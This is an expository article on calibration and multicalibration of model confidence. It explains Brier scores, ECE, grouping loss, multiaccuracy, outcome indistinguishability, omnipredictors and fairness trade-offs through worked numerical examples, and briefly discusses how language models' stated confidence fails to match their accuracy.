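# Multicalibration of model confidence and the prediction of a model's own errors

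## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be right?

A machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes usually attaches a probability to its answer. A program that reads chest X-rays may report a tumour with probability 0.8, and a bank's model may put the chance that an applicant repays a loan at 0.95. Language models can also state their confidence in an answer as a percentage when a user asks. Calibration research studies whether these probabilities match actual outcomes. Multicalibration requires them to match within each of many overlapping groups of inputs, as well as over all inputs together. Computer scientists introduced it as a standard of fairness, but it is also relevant to predicting where a model will be wrong.

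Most of the theory deals with yes-or-no labels. Every input x, say an X-ray, has a label y that is 1 (tumour) or 0 (no tumour). A predictor p gives each x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is 1. The predicted label is 1 if p(x) is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The confidence s(x) is the probability the predictor gives its predicted label, so with two labels it is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). For example, a predictor with p(x) = 0.2 predicts label 0 with confidence 0.8. The 0–1 error e is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over many inputs is the share of wrong predictions.

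The input x does not always determine the label y, since two patients whose X-rays look alike may differ in whether they have a tumour. The best possible predictor, called the Bayes-optimal predictor, gives the true probability that y is 1 among all cases with input x, written p∗(x) = E[y | x]. This probability depends on what x contains, so adding the patient's history to the X-ray can change it. Nobody observes p∗ directly, because a hospital's records show whether a patient had a tumour, not how probable it was. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give this as the reason there are two ways to judge a predictor. One is to score its forecasts against the labels case by case, and the other is to check whether its probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

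### Confidence as a forecast

A model's confidence is a forecast of the probability that its predicted label is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the "probability of correctness". This definition also works for models with more than two possible answers. A program that picks one of a thousand object names is still either right or wrong, so its confidence is a forecast of a yes-or-no event. Whatever statisticians and meteorologists have worked out about forecasts of rain therefore applies directly to confidence. However, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration*, this kind of forecast gives no information about the probabilities of the answers the model did not choose.

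The usual score for such forecasts goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A confidence of 0.8 costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 when the answer is right and 0.8² = 0.64 when it is wrong. Suppose the true chance of being right is q and the confidence is s. The expected squared error is then

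(s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when s equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. The second term is noise that no forecast can remove. An observed score is the sum of the two, so it doesn't show how large each one is. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15, which may be as good as the problem allows, or may be poor if a better model would score close to 0.

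### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration compares forecasts with frequencies instead. In the classic definition of Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events given a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. For confidence the condition reads

P(the predicted label is right | s(x) = v) = v, for every value v that the confidence takes.

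Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. (A predictor whose p is calibrated in this sense also has a calibrated s. The reverse can fail, because s = 0.8 lumps together the inputs with p = 0.8 and those with p = 0.2, and errors on the two can cancel.)

Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast without knowing where it came from. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain, p∗, would carry the umbrella whenever p∗ was at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, a person who has only the forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to it, even if it is far from p∗ on particular days.

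The common measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the inputs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs. Here is an invented model on 1,000 inputs:

| Confidence | Inputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
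| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The model's ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05. The model is overconfident, mostly at the top of its confidence range.

Real models are often like this or worse. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer image classifier of an old design with a 110-layer network on the same pictures. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Newer models can be overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, lists 123 answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave with a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100. Their average stated confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. But some models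 are underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 language models on 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score and was underconfident on all four types of question.

The most extreme figures come from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then assign a probability to each. The mean probability was 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103, with an ECE of 0.513. The ECE nearly equals the gap between the two averages, so the stated probabilities must have been too high across almost all of their range. Part of the gap may come from the selection, since choosing the problems with the highest estimates also tends to choose overestimates. The Brier score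 was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a flat forecast of 0.103 for every conjecture would have received.

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, and without bins, a tiny change in the predictions can change it sharply. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that gives 0.5 to both has an ECE of zero. If the predictions change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, each input is assessed separately, with observed frequencies of 0 and 1, and the ECE rises to 0.499. No user would care about the difference between the two predictors. Researchers have since proposed smoothed measures that avoid such jumps.

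### What calibration leaves out

The flat forecast in the conjecture study points to a weakness that a better measure of calibration would not fix. Anyone who knows the base rate of an event can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting that rate every time. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes two extremes among well-calibrated experts: the perfect forecaster, who gives only 0 or 1 and is always correct, and the useless forecaster, who repeats the probability that the listener already had. A classifier can be useless in the same sense. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a set of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture has an ECE of zero.

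*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is miscalibrated because it rains on all of the 75% days. The third forecaster's Brier score is still only 0.0625, and most people would prefer this forecast to the second.

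The Brier score separates the three because it is the sum of two parts. The first, calibration, is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency observed when the forecaster gave it. The second, which Foster and Hart call refinement, is the variance of the outcomes among cases that received the same forecast. The constant forecaster has no calibration error, but it gives wet and dry days the same forecast, so its whole score comes from refinement.

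Flattening a forecast can improve its measured calibration. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) observes that replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. This is because forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low now fall in one bin, where their errors offset each other.

The same offsetting can happen in a model whose confidence looks sound. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and the model predicts label 1 with confidence 0.8 on every input.

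| | Share of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | one half | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Group B | one half | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All inputs | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model has 80% confidence in every prediction and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But its confidence is too low in group A and too high in group B. If nothing else in the input helps predict the label, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B. Label 1 is then the best choice for every input, so no other model could be more accurate, and only the confidence is wrong. A clinic that relied on this confidence to send every case with more than a 25% chance of error to a second reader would send none, because the estimated chance is always 20%, although the model errs 30% of the time in group B.

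Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of fault, in which cases with different true probabilities share one forecast, grouping loss. In their example, a calibrated classifier gives a set of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer, but everybody in one subgroup has it and only 20% in the other do. The subgroups must be equal in size to average 0.6. The mean squared error for these people is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the risk is uniform within each subgroup, 0.08 of that is noise and 0.16 is grouping loss, which a calibration check doesn't detect.

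A result from language models resembles the two-group example. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers to computer-security questions with confidences between 70% and 80%. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which most people would accept as calibrated. The researchers then split the answers by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% where that reasoning compared several plausible answers and 90.6% on the rest, although mean confidence was nearly the same in both groups (75.6% and 76.4%). The researchers had already corrected these confidences topic by topic, so a check on computer security as a whole would have shown little error.

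We can't require the right probability on each input, because a model would have to learn p∗ from labels that don't reveal it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from lending that shows why calibration on a large group is not enough. If a bank assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying, its predictions are calibrated on that community, but it turns away members who would have repaid. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration on every group in a chosen collection and protects those applicants if one of the groups identifies them.

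In the two-group example, the model's confidence implies a 20% chance of error on every input, but the actual error rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. Anyone who knows which group an input belongs to can therefore predict the model's errors better than its confidence does. A second model, trained on a record of the first model's mistakes, could also do this. It might be given the same input, the first model's internal computations, or facts the first model never had, such as a doctor's notes to go with an X-ray. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model given more information than the confidence can predict the first model's errors better than the confidence does.

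## What does multicalibration require?

Multicalibration requires calibration inside every group of a chosen collection. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, write the exact condition as

E[y | p(x) = v, x ∈ G] = v, for every value v that p takes and every group G in the collection.

Among the members of G with prediction 0.8, label 1 must occur 80% of the time. Its frequency must also match every other value the predictor gives, in every group in the collection. The model that is 80% confident on every input fails if the collection includes group A, because 90% of its predictions for that group are right.

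As with ordinary calibration, if the condition holds for p, it also holds for confidence. Among the members of G with confidence 0.8, the predicted label is then right 80% of the time.

No predictor learned from a finite sample will meet the condition exactly, so the original definition allows a tolerance α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor α-calibrated on a set S if it is possible to exclude at most a fraction α of S so that, for every v, the remaining members with prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. The predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of sets if it is α-calibrated on every set in it. With α = 0.05 and a group of 1,000 people, up to 50 may be excluded, and those of the rest with prediction 0.8 must have an average true probability between 0.75 and 0.85. The exclusion is allowed because the predictor may give some values to only a few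 people, and the true rate for so few is hard to estimate from a sample.

### Which groups count?

Earlier work on fairness asked for calibration on a few large, often disjoint groups, such as races or genders. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also wanted to protect the subgroups within those groups. They did not ask for calibration on every subset of the population, because that would essentially require p∗ itself.

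One of their examples shows that the demand would also be unreasonable. An algorithm forecasts the weather a year ahead, giving each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and on two in B. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, but the mayor of A may complain that her two sunny days were just as sunny as B's eight and were given a much higher chance of rain. Nothing known in advance distinguished A's sunny days from its rainy ones. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) similarly point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

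Multicalibration covers only computationally identifiable sets, meaning sets for which some computation from a chosen family can decide, from a person's data alone, whether that person belongs. The family might contain all combinations of four attributes (say, self-employed, under 30, renting, no earlier loan), all small decision trees, or all circuits up to a certain size. A richer family makes the requirement stronger. The sets need not be defined by race, gender or any other sensitive attribute.

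A large number of groups doesn't by itself make the requirement strong. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* that a predictor that gives everyone the base rate will be approximately multicalibrated even on a very large number of randomly selected groups, because each group has about the same share of 1s as the whole population.

If the collection contains a single group with everyone in it, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. If instead every input x is its own group, all cases in a group share the prediction p(x), so the condition becomes p(x) = E[y | x], which only the Bayes-optimal predictor p∗ satisfies. p∗ also satisfies the condition for every other collection. Between these extremes, Globus-Harris and colleagues show that multicalibration guarantees that the predictor is p∗ if and only if, on every part of the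 population where p∗ varies, some function in the class that defines the groups predicts the label with a lower squared error than the best constant does.

### Overlapping groups

Suppose two yes-or-no attributes, A and B, divide the inputs into four equal cells, and the predictor gives 0.5 to everything.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Prediction | True rate of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | one quarter | 0.5 | 0.8 |
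| A only | one quarter | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B only | one quarter | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Neither | one quarter | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Group A consists of the first two cells, so its true rate is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. Group B and the whole population also have a true rate of 0.5. The predictor is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on the collection {everyone, A, B}, although its prediction is off by 0.3 in every cell. Its guesses are right half the time, while someone who looked at both attributes could guess the label correctly 80% of the time.

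Multicalibration thus guarantees calibration on the listed groups, but not on their intersections. In this case, adding "A and B" to the collection would be enough to determine the prediction in all four cells. The predictor must give "A and B" 0.8. Calibration on group A then requires 0.2 for "A only", calibration on group B requires 0.2 for "B only", and calibration on the whole population requires 0.8 for "neither".

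Kearns and colleagues use the same pattern to illustrate what they call fairness gerrymandering. Their hypothetical classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, but no black women do. Their standard of fairness is the rate of positive labels, not calibration, but the arithmetic is the same. They also found violations of this kind when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

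Overlap also makes multicalibration harder than calibration on disjoint groups. One can correct disjoint groups separately because changing the predictions in one doesn't affect the others. When groups A and B overlap, correcting the predictions for A also changes them for the members of B who are in A. One solution is to divide the population into cells according to which groups each input belongs to, and predict the average label in each cell. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that this works for a small, fixed number of groups. But k groups can produce up to 2ᵏ cells, so ten groups can produce 1,024 and thirty more than a billion, most of them without any data. Multicalibration on the original groups is a weaker requirement than calibration in every cell, which is why the predictor in the table passes.

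### From groups to weight functions

Most of the theory replaces groups with weight functions. A weight function c gives each input a number between −1 and 1, which may depend on the input and on the prediction. Gollakota and colleagues define the multicalibration error of p with respect to a class C of such functions as

max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) · c]|.

One such function c picks out a group G at a given confidence level, for example by equalling 1 if x is in G and p(x) lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Inputs with c = 0 add nothing to the average, so E[(y − p)c] equals the share of inputs that meet both conditions, multiplied by the gap between their average label and their average prediction. Take the model that predicts label 1 with confidence 0.8 everywhere and is right 90% of the time in A and 70% in B, where A and B are now the two halves of the population. With c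 = 1 on A and 0 on B, the average is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05. With c = 1 on A and −1 on B, the underestimate in A and the overestimate in B add up instead of cancelling, and the average is 0.1.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, write the weight as a product c(x) · w(p(x)), where c selects inputs and w selects predictions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses the same form to recover familiar measures. If c is always 1 and w can be any function with values from −1 to 1, the largest average is the expected calibration error (ECE) without bins. Gopalan and Hu prove this by finding the w that maximizes the average, which is +1 at every prediction that is too low and −1 at every prediction that is too high, so each gap counts as positive. If w may only change gradually with p, the largest average is the smooth calibration error,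 one of the measures that avoid the sudden jumps of ECE.

The choice of what c may depend on matters as much as its shape. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- c depends only on the prediction, which gives ordinary calibration.
- c also depends on the input features, which gives multicalibration.
- c also depends on some further representation of the input, which they call representation-aware multicalibration. This may be internal, such as the last layers of the network that computes p, or external, such as another model's output or a doctor's observations.

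A powerful enough c could recompute an internal representation from the input, but no c can recover a doctor's observations from an X-ray that doesn't contain them. A predictor can therefore be multicalibrated for complicated functions of the X-ray and still fail for a simple function of the patient's history.

A weight function whose average weighted error exceeds α in absolute value is called a witness to a violation of size α, and searching a class for a witness is called auditing. In the four-cell example, any weight that is the sum of a function of A and a function of B gives an average of zero. The function that is 1 on "A and B" and on "neither", and −1 on the other two cells, gives 0.3. An audit with decision trees of depth one would therefore find no error, while trees of depth two would find all of it. If c can be any function of the input, the average is largest when c is +1 where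 p∗ is above p and −1 where it is below. The multicalibration error is then the average distance between p and p∗, which is zero only for the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### Multiaccuracy

If the weight functions ignore the prediction, the condition is much weaker and requires only that the average prediction in each group equal the average label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this condition, which later papers call multiaccuracy, alongside multicalibration. They show its weakness with a group in which everyone has a true probability of one half. A predictor that assigns 1 to half of the members and 0 to the rest is right on average, even though it gives different predictions to people with the same true probability.

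Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, place a third condition between the two. Calibrated multiaccuracy asks for the right average in every group and for calibration over the population as a whole. They argue that it keeps several of the benefits of multicalibration at a much lower cost. For confidence, though, it can miss exactly the kind of error that matters. Here is an invented predictor that uses the values 0.8 and 0.2 equally often in each of two equal groups:

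| Group | Prediction | True rate of label 1 | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The average prediction and the average label are both 0.5 in each group, so the predictor is multiaccurate. Over the whole population, label 1 occurs 80% of the time where the prediction is 0.8 and 20% of the time where it is 0.2, so the predictor is also calibrated. Yet it is underconfident in A and overconfident in B. In B, the predictions of 0.8 are too high and the predictions of 0.2 are too low, and these errors cancel in the group's average.

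A weaker condition than full multicalibration can catch this. Gopalan and colleagues define a sequence of conditions that starts with multiaccuracy and lets w be a polynomial in p of increasing degree. The first condition after multiaccuracy also requires E[c(x) · p(x) · (y − p(x))] to be close to zero. In group B, predictions of 0.8 now count four times as much as predictions of 0.2, so the errors no longer cancel, and the average is −0.015.

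### How large is a failure?

Researchers agree on what perfect multicalibration is, but they measure departures from it differently, and the measures disagree most about small groups.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines multicalibration error as the largest group-weighted ECE. For a group G, the weighted ECE is the sum of the absolute values of E[(v − y) · 1{x ∈ G, p(x) = v}] over all predictions v, where the indicator 1{x ∈ G, p(x) = v} is 1 for members of G with prediction v and 0 for all other inputs. This sum equals the ECE inside the group multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, a group with half of the inputs may have an ECE of 0.02, and a group with 2% of them may have an ECE of 0.5. The weighted ECE of a group with a share of one in a million can never exceed one millionth. When every input is its own group, the exact condition therefore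 forces p∗, but a weighted tolerance hardly constrains the predictor, even with a million such tiny groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same α inside every group, and restrict the collection to groups above a minimum size. They also measure the error relative to the number of people who receive each prediction. Otherwise, they note, a predictor could get around the requirement by using many different values, each for very few people. Noarov and Roth limit the average squared gap inside a group to α divided by the group's share, so the tolerance grows as groups shrink. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) divides each group's calibration error by the amount of noise expected in a group of that size, then takes the largest result. For groups with similar predictions, this amounts to multiplying the error by the square root of the group's share, which reduces the errors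 of small groups less than multiplying by the share itself would.

Globus-Harris and colleagues square the weighted gap at each prediction before averaging. They also state that the average absolute gap is at least as large as this squared measure and at most as large as its square root. With a squared error of 0.0001, the absolute error can therefore be as large as 0.01.

The differences are easy to see on a single failure. In the four-cell example, the group "A and B" has a quarter of the inputs and a gap of 0.3, and the measures give it these values:

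| Measure | How it treats the gap of 0.3 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, smallest α | gap inside the group | 0.3 |
| *Measuring multi-calibration* | gap × square root of share | 0.15 |
| Worst group-weighted ECE | gap × share | 0.075 |
| Noarov and Roth, smallest α | squared gap × share | 0.0225 |
| Globus-Harris and colleagues | (gap × share) squared | 0.0056 |

An error of 0.02 may thus be negligible or serious, depending on the definition used. The abbreviation MCE is also ambiguous. Gollakota and colleagues use it for the weight-function error, but in much of the calibration literature it means maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin, which doesn't involve groups. By that definition, a model with gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 in its four bins has an MCE of 0.10. *MCGrad* (2025), a paper on multicalibration for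 large-scale systems, uses MCE for a normalised worst-group error.

Gollakota and colleagues use two measures. Their theorem uses the weight-function error, which gives little weight to small groups. In their experiments, they compute a smoothed ECE within each group and report the largest, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

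## What does multicalibration guarantee, and what does it not?

A hospital might accept a model's answer when its confidence is at least 0.8 and send all other cases to a doctor. If the confidence is multicalibrated, the hospital can work out the error rate among the accepted cases in any listed group by adding up the errors at each confidence level. Here is an invented group of 1,000 patients:

| Confidence | Patients | Chance of error | Expected errors if accepted |
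|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 400 | 0.30 | (sent to a doctor) |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.20 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |

The hospital accepts 600 answers and should expect 85 errors, a rate of 14.2%. For any group G and threshold t, the sum is

P(e = 1 | x ∈ G, s(x) ≥ t) = Σ P(s(x) = v | x ∈ G, s(x) ≥ t) · (1 − v), over all v ≥ t.

This equals one minus the average confidence of the accepted cases, so it is at most 1 − t. The sum is correct because, under multicalibration, the actual error rate in G at each confidence level v is 1 − v. Ordinary calibration ensures this only for all inputs together, so the clinic in the two-group example would overlook the higher error rate in group B.

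Conversely, if the stated error rate is correct in G above every threshold, it is also correct in G at each level, because subtracting the total above one threshold from the total above the next lower one leaves the total for a single level.

The guarantee covers decisions that depend only on the confidence and on membership in a listed group. Gopalan and Hu make the same restriction in their umbrella example. If the hospital's staff also hold back cases that look odd to them, the accepted cases form a different set, which multicalibration may not cover.

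### Real and simulated outcomes

A predictor can also generate outcomes, by giving each input x a simulated label ỹ that is 1 with probability p(x). In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask whether anyone could tell these labels from real ones. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with the program's prediction and an outcome, and must judge whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

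A test A takes an input, an outcome and the prediction, and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test in the class satisfies

|P(A(x, y, p(x)) = 1) − P(A(x, ỹ, p(x)) = 1)| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related classes of tests and groups and with some loss in the tolerances. With weight functions the reason fits in one line. Write A₁ for the test's result when the outcome is 1 and A₀ for its result when the outcome is 0. The difference between the two probabilities is then

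E[(y − p(x)) · (A₁ − A₀)].

A₁ − A₀ is a weight function because it is always −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on the input and the prediction. A test that separates real from simulated outcomes therefore identifies a multicalibration failure. For the model that predicts label 1 with confidence 0.8 everywhere, one such test returns 1 when the input is in group A and the outcome is 1. The test returns 1 for 45% of real cases and 40% of simulated ones.

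The equivalence assumes that the board sees predictions only for the patients in its files. If it sees no predictions, the equivalent condition is multiaccuracy. If it can also query the program about other patients, or read its code, multicalibration is no longer enough. Dwork and colleagues show, under the standard assumption that a certain counting problem on graphs is hard, that passing even simple tests that query the predictor can require a far more complex predictor. They therefore argue that auditors of risk scores used in courts should be able to query the program as well as see its past predictions.

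### One predictor for many losses

The same forecasting error may harm some users more than others. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that estimates whether a person has an infectious disease. How much harm a missed case does depends on whether the person wants to take a stroll or work in a nursing home. The usual method is to train a separate model for each loss function. In one of the paper's examples, the best linear classifier changes direction with the relative weight of the two kinds of error, so adjusting the output of a classifier trained for one weighting cannot produce the best classifier for another.

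An omnipredictor is a single predictor p that works for every loss in a family. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from action t when the label is y. For each loss in the family, some function k must turn predictions into actions so that the expected loss of k(p(x)) is at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in a comparison class C, which may differ from loss to loss. The function k requires no further data because it picks the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability. For squared error, that action is p(x) itself. In the umbrella example, it is to carry an umbrella whenever p(x) is at least 0.1.

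Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for every loss that is convex in t and does not change too fast with t. Their argument compares k with a rule c from C, on the inputs that share one prediction v:

1. The rule c may prescribe many different actions for these inputs. Replace each action by the average of c over the inputs with the same label. Nobody could do this in practice, since it uses the label, but for a convex loss it cannot raise the expected loss.
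2. Multicalibration makes c and y almost uncorrelated among inputs with prediction v. The average of c is therefore nearly the same for both labels, and a single overall average can replace the two at little cost.
3. The rule now prescribes one action for all these inputs. Since label 1 occurs among them at rate v, no single action has a lower expected loss than k(v).

The excess loss is at most 2αB, where α bounds the absolute covariance between c and y, averaged over the predicted values, and B is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with t. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, a user's loss is at most 0.02 higher than with the best rule in C.

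Simulated outcomes offer another proof. As *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains, actions based on calibrated predictions incur the same loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones. For simulated outcomes p is the true probability, so k(p) does at least as well as any rule c. What remains is to show that c has about the same loss on both kinds of outcome. The difference is

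E[(y − p(x)) · (ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)))],

which is small if the second factor, suitably scaled, belongs to the class of weight functions. This proof does not need a convex loss, but the class must then be chosen with the losses in mind.

### A change in the mix of inputs

The two-group model is calibrated only because A and B are equally common. If B grows to 80% of the inputs, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74, while the confidence stays at 0.8. A model with confidence 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B would also have an average confidence of 0.74, and would stay calibrated for any mix of the two groups.

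*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a method for drawing valid conclusions about many populations from one source of data, even if those populations are not known in advance. According to *Multi-CATE* (2024), the predictor's average estimate has only a small bias for any mix of inputs within a broad class.

The method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes and the chance of label 1 for a given input stays the same. Let w(x) be the frequency of x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. The average of y − p(x) in the new population then equals E[w(x) · (y − p(x))] in the old one. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the training data and 60% of a new hospital's patients. Then w(x) is 3 for them and 0.5 for everyone else. Dividing by 3 gives a weight function with values 1 and 1/6, and if this function is in the class, the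 average prediction at the new hospital is off by at most 3α.

*HappyMap* (2023) notes that multiaccuracy is enough for estimating averages, because this calculation uses no weights that depend on the prediction. Calibration at each confidence level in the new population requires weights that multiply w(x) by a function of p(x). If w is not in the class, the predictor still does about as well as the best reweighting in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) likewise bounds the error by how closely the class can approximate w. The guarantee does not cover a new strain of a disease that changes the chance of illness for patients with the same symptoms, or kinds of patients absent from the training data.

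### Unlisted groups and small groups

A predictor can be multicalibrated for a large class of weight functions and still be miscalibrated on a simple group. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the input is three random bits, and the label is 1 when an even number of them are 1. A predictor that gives 0.5 to all eight inputs is perfectly multicalibrated for every weighted sum of the bits, because no single bit is correlated with the label. But of the four inputs with at least two 1s, three have label 1 (110, 101 and 011) and only 111 has label 0. A rule that answers 1 for these four inputs and 0 for the others is wrong 25% of the time, while guessing from the predictor alone is wrong half the time.

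The predictor in this example is also uninformative. A hospital with a threshold of 0.8 would accept none of its answers, so the threshold guarantee would be useless to the hospital. Multicalibration can't rule out such a predictor if the listed groups are coarse.

Two well-calibrated predictors can also be informative about different things. Jessica, writing on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes two predictors of a two-dimensional state, each perfect on a different dimension and uninformed about the other. If the dimensions were rain and wind, a farmer and a sailor might prefer different predictors, but they couldn't tell which to use from the predictors' calibration.

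The guarantees still hold for small groups, but they are weak. Multicalibration error weights each gap between the actual and stated error rates by the share of inputs it affects, so if a group's accepted members are 1% of all inputs, an error of 0.01 allows any gap. The omniprediction guarantee weakens in the same way. For actions and losses between 0 and 1, with B = 1 and α = 0.01, Gopalan and colleagues bound the excess loss inside a group at 0.08 if the group is half the population. If the group is 1% of the population, the bound is 4, which is more than the largest possible loss.

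Dwork and colleagues show that such weighting allows a predictor with many different values to stay within the limit even if its predictions are meaningless. With α = 0.01, for example, a predictor could give each person one of 100 values at random. Each value would go to about 1% of the people, so no combination of group and value could break the limit.

### Unequal false-positive rates

Multicalibration doesn't prevent a predictor's mistakes from falling more heavily on one group, which many people would call unfair. In the rain example, the forecasts of 80% for city A and 20% for city B are calibrated in both cities. If a forecast of at least 50% counts as predicting rain, both dry days in A are false positives and none of the eight dry days in B are, so the false-positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

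Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a related standard called balance. It requires that people with the same outcome receive the same average prediction in every group. They cite three papers that prove that calibration and balance are incompatible except in special cases, and a short calculation shows why. Let r be the share of a group with label 1, m₁ the average prediction for its members with label 1, and m₀ the average for those with label 0. Calibration makes the group's average prediction equal to r, so

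r · m₁ + (1 − r) · m₀ = r, and therefore r = m₀ / (1 − m₁ + m₀).

If two calibrated groups have the same m₁ and m₀, they must have the same r. For example, with m₁ = 0.7 and m₀ = 0.3, only groups in which half the members have label 1 can be calibrated. The exception is perfect prediction, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, where the denominator is zero and r can take any value.

The same calculation applies to the true probabilities p∗, so a predictor may have to become less accurate to achieve balance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equal error rates are the right goal in some settings, but prefer to strengthen calibration. Multicalibration therefore allows a model to have three times the error rate on one group as on another, as long as its confidence reflects the difference.

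### The individual case

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) discusses the chance that a woman called Alice will die within 12 months. She will live through those months only once, so there is no frequency against which to check a forecast for her in particular. One could report the death rate of a group that includes her, but she belongs to many groups with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

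Multicalibration requires predictions to agree with the observed rates in every listed group a person belongs to, but this does not determine the prediction for that person. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which every outcome is fixed in advance, 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, and no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 passes every efficient test, even though it is off by 0.5 for each person. More data about each person may not help. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't reveal whether someone will repay a loan.

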